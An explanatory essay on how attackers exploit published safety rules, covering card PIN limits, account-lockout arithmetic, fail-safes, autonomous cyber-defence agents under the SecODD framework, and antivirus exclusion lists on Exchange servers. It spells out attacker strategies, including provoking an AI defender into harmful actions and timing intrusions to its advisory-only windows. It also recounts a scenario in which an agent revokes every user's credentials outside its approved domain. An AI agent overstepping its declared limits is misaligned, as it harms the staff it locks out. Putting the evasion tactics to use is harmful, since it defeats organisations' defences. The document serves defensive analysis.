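# How attackers use the published safety rules of autonomous systems

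## What a safety rule tells an attacker

Automated systems that defend or control something usually work under safety rules. These rules set what a system may do without human approval, when it must stop, what allows it to restart and what it must leave alone. Card terminals, train brakes, antivirus programs, trading software and some weapons all work under such rules. Many of the rules are public for good reasons, but anyone who wants to rob, stall or evade the system can read them too. Security researchers use the term "adaptive adversary" for an attacker who learns the defender's rules and chooses actions in response.

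### The rules and their names

An authority ceiling is the most consequential action an automated system may take without a human's approval. Contactless bank cards have one. In Britain, before the regulator loosened the rule in March 2026, a terminal could take up to £100 on a tap, and the cardholder had to enter a PIN for anything above that. Background counters also trigger a PIN request after a certain number of taps or a certain total, as UK Finance, the banks' trade body, explains to the public.

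A recovery rule sets what must be true, or how much time must pass, before a system that has stopped or lost permissions resumes. For example, an office computer account that locks after too many wrong passwords may unlock automatically after fifteen minutes (the recovery delay) or stay locked until an administrator steps in.

A certification sheet lists where, when and with what powers an automated system is approved to act. An example is a permit for a driverless shuttle bus that lists its streets, hours and top speed. These conditions make up the shuttle's operating domain.

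An exemption is something a defence is set up not to inspect or not to act on. For instance, European payment rules let ticket gates and parking machines take a card payment without the usual check on who is holding the card.

The last item is the fail-safe action, which is what a system does by design when something seems wrong, such as braking, halting or handing over to a human. In many buildings, the fire alarm releases the electric door locks so that people can get out, but this also lets anyone outside get in. NIST, the US standards institute, writes in its glossary entry *fail safe* that a fail-safe prevents damage to the things it covers, but the failure "still might cause a security compromise".

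### Why the rules are public

Some rules have to be public because equipment from different makers must work together. A card from one bank has to work in another firm's terminal in another country, so both firms need to know what to expect. According to its full title, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) covers both the checks on customers and "common and secure open standards of communication".

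Certification also needs a written rule, since an assessor cannot check a system against an unwritten figure. Vague wording makes a rule hard to apply. On a mailing list of InCommon (2013), which runs a shared login scheme for American universities, one member had to work out which designs would satisfy a requirement that "effectively limits" wrong guesses, and whether it required a counter. Accountability is another reason to write rules down. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) want software defenders to declare their operating domain and forbidden actions, so that an auditor can later tell whether a damaging action was within those limits.

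People who use a system also need to be able to predict what it will do. TechTarget's *Account lockout policy* advises administrators to tell staff about the lockout settings. In *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*, the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, requires firms that change their limits to tell customers clearly. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explained in a public answer about card counters that a bank may count either the number of payments or the money spent since the last full check, but not both. A customer whose bank counts money can therefore make more than five payments if the total stays below €150. This information may be useful both to an honest shopper and to someone with a stolen card.

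### Four uses of a rule

An attacker who knows a rule can use it in four ways.

*Staying under a limit* means doing harm in amounts too small to trigger the defence, as when a thief keeps every purchase on a stolen card below the PIN threshold. *Setting off a response* means making the system carry out its own fail-safe action when that action does harm, as when an intruder pulls a fire alarm to unlock the doors. *Timing an attack to a recovery* means acting around the moment a stopped system resumes, which an attacker can plan for in advance if the recovery delay is published. *Working inside an exemption* means moving the attack to where the rules exempt activity from checks. The card thief, for example, might use a parking machine that doesn't require a PIN.

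Attackers can do harm by triggering a fail-safe, a risk that is easy to overlook because fail-safes sound harmless. In *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation*, Amorim, Kann and colleagues (2024) propose a checker for factory equipment that lets through only command sequences with a mathematical proof of safety. Any other command triggers a fail-safe, and they write that "Fail-safes are always safe to execute." But their threat model includes an attacker who can send any command from a compromised controller, and who can therefore trigger the fail-safe at will. The harm depends on what is being stopped. Stopping the model warehouse in their demonstration probably does little harm, but a blast furnace suffers damage unless operators shut it down in the right order. Amorim and colleagues mention a 2014 attack on a steel mill that wrecked a furnace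 in this way.

*Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (Behzadan, 2017) notes that a drone may hover when it briefly loses contact with its operator and fly home if the fault persists. An attacker who disrupts the link can therefore hold the drone in place, where it is easier to shoot down or capture. Behzadan adds a worse case, in which a military drone designed to destroy itself on capture might do so in free flight if someone faked the sensor readings that indicate a capture. This is inferred from the design without a flight test, but the inference assumes only the rule and a way to fake its trigger.

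### Account lockout, worked through

Account lockout is simple enough to illustrate all four uses with numbers. *Configuring Account Lockout* (Margosis, 2014) explains the three settings that control it in Microsoft Windows: how many failed logins lock an account, how long it stays locked, and how long after a failed login the count resets to zero. For example, an organisation might have 5,000 accounts, each of which locks after 10 wrong passwords.

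An attacker can stay under a lockout limit by trying only 9 passwords on each of 5,000 accounts, which gives 45,000 guesses without locking any account. This attacker does not much care which account opens, so they try the most popular passwords on all of them. *DALock* (2020), a paper on limiting password guesses, predicts this behavior from attackers without a particular target. If one user in 200 has picked one of those nine passwords, 25 accounts open. If the count of wrong guesses resets after 15 minutes without another, the attacker can then try nine more passwords on each account.

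A limit on failed guesses protects each account separately, but an attacker can try many accounts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allows at most 100 consecutive failures on a single account, and weighs this limit against the chance of guessing a six-digit code, which is 1 in 10,000 for one account. An attacker who makes 99 guesses on each of 5,000 accounts has nearly a two in five chance of opening at least one.

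If the attacker tries 10 wrong passwords on each of the 5,000 accounts, the 50,000 failed attempts lock out every user. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the passwords. This attack deliberately sets off the system's response, and changing the threshold does almost nothing to prevent it. Microsoft once recommended a threshold of 50, which allowed up to 200 guesses an hour on an account. The company cut it to 5 after talks with the US National Security Agency and others, then raised it to 10 because support engineers kept seeing accidental lockouts. Those changes balanced limiting an attacker's guesses against locking out users who mistype their passwords. Margosis writes that a threshold of 5 or 50 makes no difference to deliberate lockouts, because a program can make either number of attempts very quickly.

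An attacker who knows the recovery rule knows whether and when to repeat the attack. If accounts reopen after 15 minutes, the attacker can lock each one again as it opens. This takes 50,000 attempts every 15 minutes, or about 56 a second. If accounts stay locked until an administrator releases them, one round of attempts is enough, and users stay locked out while the help desk works through the accounts.

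Windows does not count a failed login toward a lockout if it uses either of the account's two previous passwords, so that a phone with an old saved password does not lock out its owner straight away. This exemption is of little use to an attacker, because the exempt attempts fail anyway.

An obvious fix is to add a second counter that totals failed logins across all accounts. One member of the InCommon list suggested a version that blocks an internet address after a set number of failures, regardless of which accounts are involved. Suppose the organisation sets a shared counter at 2,000 failures an hour, well above what its users produce by mistyping. The calculations below ignore those users' mistakes.

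| Rule | Guesses in an hour before the shared counter trips | Failed attempts that shut out all 5,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per account, no shared counter | No shared limit; 45,000 in one pass | 50,000 |
| Shared counter of 2,000, which closes login for everyone | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| Shared counter of 2,000 per source, which blocks that source | 1,999 per source | 50,000, from 25 sources |

The shared counter works well against attackers who stay under a limit. It cuts the number of guesses they can make from 45,000 to fewer than 2,000, and spreading the guesses over more accounts no longer helps. But if the counter runs separately for each address, an attacker with 23 addresses can still make all 45,000.

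How well the counter protects against an attacker who wants to set off a response depends on what happens when it reaches its limit. If login closes for everyone, the organisation has cut the effort needed for the attack to one twenty-fifth. If only the offending source loses access, the attacker can still lock 200 accounts before being blocked, and could choose those of the whole IT department.

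Better ways of counting wrong passwords have the same problem. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a paper on login security, recommends schemes such as DALock that weigh each wrong password by how common it is, since genuine users rarely type a common password by accident. This works well against an attacker with nine popular guesses, but someone who wants the account locked can lock it sooner by typing common passwords on purpose. Microsoft now offers a "smart" lockout designed to keep the genuine user in while shutting the attacker out, but says it cannot guarantee this. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a widely used security standard, lists lockout attacks alongside password guessing as something a login service must withstand. Its remedies include softer lockouts and delays that grow with each failure, which an attacker can still trigger but gains less from.

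The most thorough fix in Margosis is to turn lockout off, so that attackers can't trigger it. Margosis advises this where staff sign in with a smart card and Windows has replaced the password with a random value, because guessing that value is hopeless.

### Kerckhoffs's principle, and why it fits awkwardly

Basing security on something the attacker cannot guess is an old idea. In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third requires, among other things, a key that the correspondents can change at will. By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant keeping the tables, codebooks and apparatus secret. He worried that if many people in an army carry the system, any engagement may reveal it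 to the enemy, however loyal those people are.

Kerckhoffs's principle, in its usual short form, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known. Its opposite, security through obscurity, relies on the attacker not knowing how the system works. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon turned the principle into a working assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption pessimistic and hence safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out how the system works. Both men advised designing as if the enemy already had a copy of the system, but neither advised publishing it.

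This advice is hard to apply to safety rules because they have no equivalent of a cipher's key, which the owner can change after a leak while keeping the rest of the system. Braking whenever a signal is lost is part of how a train behaves, and a time limit is part of how a locked account behaves. The owner can change the rule, but for a train that requires new engineering and new approvals, and outsiders can watch the new behaviour just as they watched the old.

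Shannon explains why. A cipher with only one possible key "has no secrecy", because the enemy knows as much as the intended receiver. A message stays secret only if the sender might have used other keys. A fixed safety rule is like the one-key cipher. A defender can restore some uncertainty by choosing the rule at random, as some airport patrols do, but brakes need to work predictably.

Even for ciphers, Kerckhoffs thought a changeable key was essential but a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on through a long campaign. The test that carries over to safety rules is to assume the attacker has read the rule and ask how much they gain from it. Account lockout fails this test badly when the passwords are weak.

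### Published and inferred rules

Outsiders can learn an unpublished rule by watching or testing the system, and a rule learned this way is called an inferred rule. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as the ways enemies obtain cipher systems. A login page's rules are much easier to learn, because anyone can type wrong passwords and see what happens. *AdaptAuth* cites Bonneau and Preibusch's survey of 150 web applications, which found that 126 still allowed a login after 100 failed attempts and never locked the account or the address. An attacker can run the same test on their own account without alerting a victim.

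Keeping a safety rule secret is more useful when the rule is harder to discover by testing. Secrecy adds almost no protection to an account lockout rule, which is easy to test. With a train or a weapon, a test may be expensive, visible and hard to repeat, and the attacker may draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rule inferred from tests can also change without the attacker knowing. A published rule is free and exact, and changes to it are usually announced.

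Many rules fall between the two. NIST publishes its limit of 100 failures but lets agencies set a lower one, so a reader learns the maximum but has to test to find the actual setting. Similarly, the public explanation of the counters on British bank cards mentions a certain number of taps without giving the number. A thief who worked it out would still not know how many taps the owner had made since last entering the PIN, and might be asked for it on the first purchase.

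## Automated network defenders that declare their limits

An automated network defender is software that watches an organisation's computers for signs of a break-in and responds to them. It may isolate a machine from the network, revoke credentials (passwords, keys and login sessions) that an intruder could be using, or restore a damaged system from a clean copy. Each response does harm if the alarm is false. For example, users can't reach an isolated server, and revoking a password locks out its owner. Operators therefore limit what the software may do without a person's approval, and some researchers now want operators to declare those limits in a document.

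### How these defenders work, and who uses them

*Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) tests a defender built at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation. The defender protects web applications that run in containers, software packages that are easy to discard and restart. Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, regularly checks whether each one responds and restarts any that doesn't. TNO's software runs beside the application and intercepts this check. If it has seen signs of a break-in followed by signs of malicious code, it withholds the healthy reply, and Kubernetes replaces the container with a clean one. The restart erases anything the intruder left in memory or temporary files.

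The software detected the attack in every run, and restarting the container removed the malicious code. But two safeguards against overreaction weakened the defence. After noticing an attack technique, the software ignored quick repeats of it, so that one incident would not keep raising the alarm level. Kubernetes also delays the restart of a container that has already restarted too often. An attacker who knew these rules could repeat a step while the software was ignoring it, or force restarts until the container stayed down for longer. Gijsen and colleagues found both problems by accident, using attack scripts they had written by hand. They doubt that any one setting will suit every application and every attack.

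Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, notes that ordinary security tools already block suspicious connections and quarantine suspected malware automatically, but leave people to plan the wider response and recovery. A 2023 joint report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no system in operational use that did all of this on its own.

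Defenders have since automated more of their work, but less than attackers have. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that most of the attacking agents it covered worked without human approval. Defensive agents had less autonomy, and security teams mostly used language models to assist human analysts. Kang and colleagues write in *SecODD* that fully unattended defence is still not common practice, although supervised teams of people and software are becoming practical.

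Automation has gone further in repairing flaws before an attack than in responding to one. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which banned human help. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those. A team can test a patch before installing it, whereas a response to a live intrusion has to work immediately on a system in use.

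In September 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. His reasons, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), were that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defender's often does not, and that a wrong defensive move can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concluded that organisations should not yet rely on defensive agents, and should start with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports. The NCSC is nevertheless planning a national system of such agents, called Cyber Shield. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*, each organisation would keep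 control of its own agents.

### The declaration in SecODD

SecODD is a proposed framework for governing software defenders while they are running. At its centre is a declaration of the defender's operating domain, which works as a certification sheet. Kang and colleagues took the idea of such a domain from the regulation of self-driving cars. A defender's domain is a set of permitted combinations, each with four parts: a class of asset (A), a time window (T), a level of data sensitivity (D) and a response (P). In symbols,

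ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

The right-hand side contains every possible combination, and the domain contains only those that the operator has approved. An operator might approve isolating a test machine with internal data on it during normal supervised hours, but not during a migration. The sample declaration in the paper, for a company's security team, comes to roughly this:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Consequence |
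|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines not used for live work; accounts in a test area | Accounts that control access to live systems; services that customers use | The agent may isolate or revoke inside the domain; outside it, two people must approve |
| Time | Normal supervised operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software deployments and change freezes | The agent only gives advice if its information about current changes is missing or old |
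| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | Sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit authorisation beforehand |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic down, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policy across several customers' systems | A forbidden action costs the operator its safe-harbour status |

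The operator can let the domain expand temporarily under stated conditions. For example, if there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh proof that a system is in a trusted state, the agent might be allowed to isolate a live machine that it would normally have to leave alone.

The agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state, it acts alone, but only in ways that the team can undo within a set time, such as quarantining one machine. In the high-impact state, it may take serious steps authorised in advance, such as freezing the account that a critical service runs under, and a person must review them afterwards. In the halted state, it stops acting and keeps only minimal powers.

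The advisory, reversible and high-impact states each have their own tier of obligations. An advisory product needs only ordinary AI governance. An agent that takes reversible actions also needs a risk assessment, logs, controls on updates, and ways to override it and undo its actions. For a high-impact agent, the operator must also obtain formal authorisation and independent validation, take financial responsibility for damage, report to a registry and meet the full "Mitigation Safe Harbor".

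To qualify for the safe harbour, an operator must meet seven conditions. It must declare the agent's domain and forbidden actions, keep people ready to authorise and review high-impact steps, and have independent evaluators test the agent. It must also keep tamper-evident logs and install safety updates on time. It must provide more than one way to override the agent and rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule. It must report incidents to the registry at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. An operator that meets these conditions has evidence that it took due care, but Kang and colleagues do not offer it legal immunity.

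They also give a formula for how much of the responsibility for an action points back to the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α·(1 if the action was outside the domain, otherwise 0) + β·(1 − P) + γ·(1 if a safe-harbour condition failed, otherwise 0)

Here P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time, which the operator estimates from its records, and a policymaker sets the weights α, β and γ. If all three weights are 1, an action inside the domain, with every condition met and P at 0.95, scores 0.05. An action outside the domain with P at 0.2 scores 1.8. No term in the formula depends on why the agent acted, so the first action would still score 0.05 if an attacker had tricked the agent into it.

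Under the paper's disclosure rule, vendors may not advertise an advisory product as "full autonomy" or as having "zero false positives", and product claims must disclose the tier, the declared domain and the safe-harbour status. Kang and colleagues don't specify how much detail a claim must contain, or whether it should describe the vendor's general limits or the version that each customer writes. The difference matters because a customer's version would describe the gaps in that company's defences.

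### Reading the declaration as an attacker

This part analyses a proposal, not an observed attack. Kang and colleagues recognise that attackers may target a defender's logs and guardrails, but do not model an attacker who has read the defender's declaration.

The entry on time would probably help such an adversary most. The sample domain excludes maintenance, migrations, deployments and change freezes, so an intruder who waits for one of these can expect to face human defenders with little automated help. The sample declaration doesn't give dates for these periods, but companies often announce maintenance to their customers. At other times, an attacker who can interrupt the agent's information about current changes can create an opening by making the agent fall back to giving advice.

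There is a good reason for this rule. In one of the paper's two scenarios, an agent sees a server renaming files in bulk during an approved migration, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which disrupts a service that customers use. But real ransomware can produce the same pattern, so people may find it hard to recognise during a migration, when the agent also has the least power to stop it.

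The asset entry shows where containment needs two approvals. Attackers already want to reach live accounts and customer services, so they mainly learn that the response there will be slow. They would also learn which responses to expect elsewhere. If the agent is allowed to isolate a single machine but not to revoke credentials across the organisation, an intruder with several stolen accounts can expect to lose a machine but keep the accounts until a person steps in.

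An attacker could also exploit the rule on false alarms. After the mistaken isolation, Kang and colleagues recommend suspending the agent's authority to act alone if false positives recur on the same class of critical asset. That is sensible if the agent is faulty, but an attacker could cause the false positives deliberately. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* (2004) had already described a "nuisance" adversary who keeps raising intrusion alarms, perhaps so that administrators will switch them off or ignore them before another attack. Under the suspension rule, such an adversary could get the agent's authority suspended even if the administrators still took the alarms seriously. Kang and colleagues don't say what would restore that authority, which rules for autonomous weapons also need to specify.

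Kang and colleagues also recommend that the agent wait for two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything. This makes a false alarm harder to stage, but an attacker who reads the rule knows that showing only one sign may keep the agent from acting.

### Provoking a response

An attacker may also want the agent to act, because the action itself does the damage. Published warnings more often come close to this idea than state it. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2022) warn that autonomous defences may cause unintended harm to safety, security or a system's ordinary functions. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* describes attackers who make a system label legitimate files as malware, but their aim is to destroy the defenders' trust in the system. Gijsen and colleagues come closer, writing that an "erroneous or abused" automatic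 response can damage an organisation's work and that operators must be sure of a net benefit, particularly under adversarial conditions. They also concluded from their experiments that the defender's own components need access controls, because an attacker could otherwise exploit the self-healing mechanism.

Official guidance in 2026 focuses on mistakes. Chismon's examples of harmful defensive moves are a patch that takes down the remote-access system and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. New Business summarises *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NCSC wrote with international partners, as advising organisations to start small and give agents only low-risk tasks. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports the agency's advice that an agent is not ready if its operator cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions.

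These warnings matter more when someone wants the mistake to happen. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that shuts down an old server to stop an intruder from spreading, unaware that the server handles $10 million of transactions an hour and has no backup. An ordinary intruder would trigger this shutdown only by happening to pass through that server, but an attacker who knew the agent's rule for shutting down servers could trigger it on purpose by going there and appearing to spread.

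The NCSC's framework for judging automated actions has five criteria: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ghanem also proposes five criteria, including adversarial exposure, which the NCSC's list lacks. The omission matters because a predictable response helps both the staff who work with it and anyone planning to provoke it.

### A whole organisation locked out

The second scenario in *SecODD* shows how large the damage could be. A company has given an agent too much authority, including the power to revoke credentials across the whole organisation. Maintenance work leaves some clocks slightly wrong, so legitimate users' one-time login codes, which depend on the current time, start to fail. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for a bulk attempt to use stolen passwords and revokes everyone's credentials.

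Ordinary account lockout affects one account at a time, so locking the 5,000 accounts in the earlier example took 50,000 wrong passwords, but here one decision by the agent is enough. If the help desk needed five minutes to issue new credentials to each of 5,000 people, it would take about 417 hours, or more than a full week's work for ten people. The scenario is an accident, but the agent reacted only to a pattern of failed logins, which anyone who can reach a login page can produce.

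Kang and colleagues find several faults in this deployment. The agent acted outside its domain, nobody had tested it against clock drift, it alerted a person only after acting, and there was no cap on how many accounts one decision could affect. They would take organisation-wide revocation away from the agent and require approval from both a security supervisor and the owner of the identity system. When the clocks are in doubt, they suggest smaller measures, such as slowing logins, asking for an extra check, blocking only the source of the failures or holding selected accounts.

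These changes would also help against a deliberate attacker, because staging a burst of failures would slow down logins instead of locking out the staff. However, under the same proposal the agent would drop to giving advice or halt when it detects a clock problem, so an attacker who can disturb the clocks could trigger that response. Still, staff can take over when the agent stops, whereas they can do very little if it has locked them out.

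The sample declaration needs a similar cap for isolating machines. It allows the agent to isolate them one at a time but sets no daily limit. A team can easily undo one quarantine, but having several hundred machines isolated at once would cause an outage.

### Who needs to read it

A declaration of limits shows whether a damaging action was within them. It also helps investigators tell whether the deploying organisation defined the domain badly, the vendor shipped a faulty update or an infrastructure provider failed to deliver the evidence. Without a fixed declaration, each party can blame the others.

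A declaration also helps people prepare. Kang and colleagues want the team to practise a rollback for every reversible action, and they would suspend the agent's authority if a rehearsal failed or recovery took too long. Supervisors who know which decisions will reach them can arrange to have someone qualified on duty. Other staff also benefit. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a test on a practice network, users turned machines back on after the defending agent had turned them off. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) suggests showing a countdown before the software restarts a program, with buttons to postpone the restart or restart immediately.

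All these benefits require staff, auditors and investigators to know the limits, but none requires the public to know. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a defender for NATO vehicles and networks that hides itself and its actions, because enemy malware will try to find and destroy it. Its commanders can still inspect and direct it when communications allow, so they know its rules but don't disclose them to the enemy.

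Secrecy probably protects a network defender better than it protects a login page, because an intruder who tests the defender risks discovery. But anyone can buy a commercial product and study it at leisure, and what they learn will apply to every customer who kept the default settings. Intruders can also look around once inside. Gijsen and colleagues found that an attacker who had broken into one container could observe details of the other containers and the monitoring system, even with no prior knowledge of them.

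The framework that Kang and colleagues propose includes a registry and independent evaluators. These could receive the full declaration while the public saw less, although Kang and colleagues don't discuss restricting access. The operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, to prove later that it hadn't rewritten the declaration after an incident. Customers would have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and a leak would still give attackers the full text. Restricting disclosure to evaluators is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the risk, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous rule in place.

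A vendor could also publish the tier and keep the time windows private. Buyers would learn whether the product acts alone and how serious its actions can be, which is most of what an honest advertisement needs to convey. Attackers could infer from a high-impact tier that the product has a powerful response worth provoking. But they would not learn from the tier when the agent steps back, which is the detail they could use most directly.

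Some limits may be safer if they are public. If a company truthfully announces that its agent can never revoke everyone's credentials, attackers have less reason to try to make it do so. Periods when the agent can only give advice, such as during a migration, are harder to make safe by redesign because the agent has less power then. The company can compensate by putting more people on duty during these periods, so that an intruder who has planned around a migration faces a fully staffed security team.

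## Documented exemptions in antivirus software

Makers of business software have long published lists of files and programs that antivirus software should not check. These lists are in everyday use, unlike the declarations that Kang and colleagues propose for network defenders. An administrator copies the entries into the antivirus program's settings as exemptions (the industry calls them exclusions), and the program stops checking those items. The lists are on public web pages, so attackers can read them too.

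### Why scanners need exemptions

An antivirus program checks files when other software opens them and also scans the disk on a schedule. Either check can interfere with a program using the same file. Microsoft Exchange, which runs email for many organisations, writes constantly to its databases and logs. Microsoft's *Running Windows antivirus software on Exchange servers* warns that a scanner may cause severe failures by locking or quarantining one of these files when Exchange needs to change it, so a false alarm could cut off an organisation's email.

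According to Microsoft's *Virus scanning recommendations for Enterprise computers that are running Windows*, scanning can also corrupt the databases in which Windows keeps security settings. On domain controllers, the servers that hold an organisation's accounts and copy updates to one another, it can make files look changed, so the servers copy far more than they need to. *Masquerade Attacks Against Security Software Exclusion Lists*, by McIntosh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, gives a more general reason for exemptions, which is that they let users deal with the false alarms scanners inevitably raise.

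Microsoft can't configure every antivirus product its customers might buy, so it publishes one list of recommended exemptions for all of them. Citrix, VMware, SAP and other companies do the same, according to a 2016 article in The Register, reprinted in Darknet's *Malware Writers Using Exclusion Lists To Linger* (2016). Some security companies then build the lists into their products. ESET's *Automatic exclusions* describes a setting that automatically applies Microsoft's recommended folder exemptions for Exchange. An attacker can therefore make a good guess at a server's antivirus settings without having seen the server.

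In its Windows advice, last revised in May 2025, Microsoft calls exemptions a last resort and says a system is safer without them. It tells administrators to exempt specific files, never every file with a given extension (the ending of a file's name), because unrelated files may share it. In its Exchange advice, however, Microsoft recommends exempting some extensions in case someone has moved the files. Anyone can give a file any extension, but the files in the Windows advice are in places that only administrators and the system can reach by default.

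### The Exchange case

Exchange lets staff read their email in a browser, so an Exchange server is also a web server, often one that outsiders can reach. An attacker who breaks in often leaves a web shell, a small script stored among the server's web pages that runs whatever commands the attacker sends.

Microsoft has advised antivirus exemptions since at least the 2013 version of Exchange, for which *Anti-Virus Software in the Operating System on Exchange Servers* told administrators to exempt certain folders, programs and file types. Microsoft's *Defending Exchange servers under attack* (2020) described several campaigns from that April in which intruders put web shells on Exchange servers, tried to switch off Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, and added an exemption of their own. It urged customers to keep antivirus running, and said many servers lacked it because of a "misguided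 notion" that it interfered with Exchange. Customers could easily have got that idea from Microsoft's own warning that antivirus software could cause severe failures in Exchange.

Much larger attacks followed in early 2021. A group that Microsoft calls Hafnium used previously unknown flaws in Exchange to attack chosen targets, and other groups soon exploited the same flaws. Microsoft's *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021) reported that some groups were installing web shells "as broadly as possible for future use". The trade-press article *Microsoft tells Exchange admins to revert previously recommended antivirus exclusions* recounts that the FBI obtained a rare warrant to connect to private servers and clean them.

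Some intruders installed malicious add-on modules in the web server inside Exchange. These modules can watch every request, including the passwords people type when they log in. In July 2022 Microsoft described a campaign from earlier that year in which attackers first put web shells on Exchange servers and later installed a malicious module that could export mailboxes. Such modules have the same structure as legitimate ones and mostly sit in the same folders, so scanners detect them less often.

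That autumn, after a separate attack on fewer than ten organisations, Microsoft (2022) noted that many customers exempted Exchange folders from antivirus scans to improve performance, and urged them to check whether they still needed the exemptions. Those who did could at least run one of Defender's on-demand scans, which checks the Exchange folders even if they are exempt.

On 23 February 2023, Microsoft's Exchange team withdrew its advice to exempt two folders and two programs from antivirus scanning (*Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions*, 2023). The team wrote that Exchange no longer needed these exemptions and that keeping them "may prevent detections" of web shells and malicious modules. Microsoft had tested the change with Defender on the newest version of Exchange and found no loss of performance or stability. It believed the change would also work on two older versions,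 and told customers to restore the exemptions if they had problems. Most of the other exemptions stayed on the list because Exchange still needed them to run reliably.

Exempting a program can leave a wider gap than exempting a folder. Huntress' *You Can Run, but You Can’t Hide* explains that exempting a program in Defender turns off real-time scanning of the files that the program opens. If an attacker hijacked a server's exempt web software and made it write a web shell, the exemption could therefore shield that file from real-time scanning in any folder.

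Microsoft could update its web page in a day, but that did not remove exemptions already entered on servers. SonicWall's *Interoperability with Microsoft Exchange Servers* says that the security company SentinelOne had recommended Exchange exemptions because Microsoft did, and that the old exemptions stay in place until customers remove them.

### Whether attackers used the list

Microsoft's 2023 notice described what the exemptions could hide, but did not claim that attackers had picked their hiding places from its list. Some retellings used stronger wording. *Microsoft urges Exchange admins to remove some antivirus exclusions*, from Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT), advised scanning these locations and programs because attackers often abuse them to deploy malware. Even if that is true, the attackers may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to Microsoft's list.

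How a web server works explains most of the attackers' choices of folder. A web shell has to be in a folder that the server makes available to browsers, or the attacker can't reach it, and a module has to be somewhere the server will load it from. The folders Microsoft named in its account of the 2022 campaign were not the two it dropped from the list of exemptions in 2023. One of those two holds the server's compiled copies of its own pages, so traces of a web shell can end up there even if the attacker didn't choose that folder.

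Evidence that attackers deliberately use the published list of exemptions is thin. In 2020 Microsoft wrote that Exchange servers had traditionally lacked antivirus, updates and proper configuration, and added, "Attackers know this, and they leverage this knowledge". That statement is about weak protection in general, not the published list.

The Register's article makes the stronger claim that some developers of advanced, targeted malware were using vendors' published exemptions. It attributes this to a malware researcher known by the handle UnixFreakxjp. A second, anonymous researcher had not seen this happen but thought the lists would help an attacker who knew which software a victim ran. The article gives no example of such malware, so the only support for the claim is UnixFreakxjp's statement.

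The best documented case is a set of break-ins at a European foreign ministry, which ESET described in May 2024 and attributed with medium confidence to Turla, a spying group aligned with Russia. In one server break-in, the intruders' installer was built to unpack two files into a folder exempt from scanning, and the files were later moved to their final locations. ESET saw this as a careful attempt to avoid security software, but did not explain how the intruders knew that the folder was exempt. They already had stolen credentials and access to the network, so they may have found the setting there rather than in a vendor's list.

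MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2024) covers attackers who put files in "default or otherwise well-known exclusions". Its May 2026 revision still listed only one real-world example, the hacking group Turla. The single example may understate how common the practice is, since investigators are less likely to find a file that the scanner skips.

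Defenders can use the published lists too. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for File/Path Exclusions* (2025) advises them to watch for new files in folders known to be exempt, such as Exchange's.

### Hiding the list on each machine

The exemptions set on a particular computer are more useful to an intruder than a vendor's general list, because they show exactly what the scanner skips there. According to TechRadar's *Windows 10 antivirus weakness lets attackers evade detection*, SentinelOne researcher Antonio Cocomazzi reported in January 2022 that any user of an affected Windows 10 computer could read Microsoft Defender's list of exemptions with a single query. BornCity's *Microsoft probably secretly fixes vulnerability in Defender under Windows* (2022) explains that Windows 11 did not have the weakness, which had reportedly existed for eight years. The news site Bleeping Computer ran a sample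 of the Conti ransomware from an exempt folder, and Defender raised no alert.

Microsoft changed the permissions on its antivirus exemption list in February 2022 without announcing it. Bitdefender reported that users then needed administrator rights to read the list. The change helps against an intruder who has taken over only an ordinary employee's account. An intruder with administrator rights can still read the list or add a new exemption, as the intruders on Exchange servers did in 2020.

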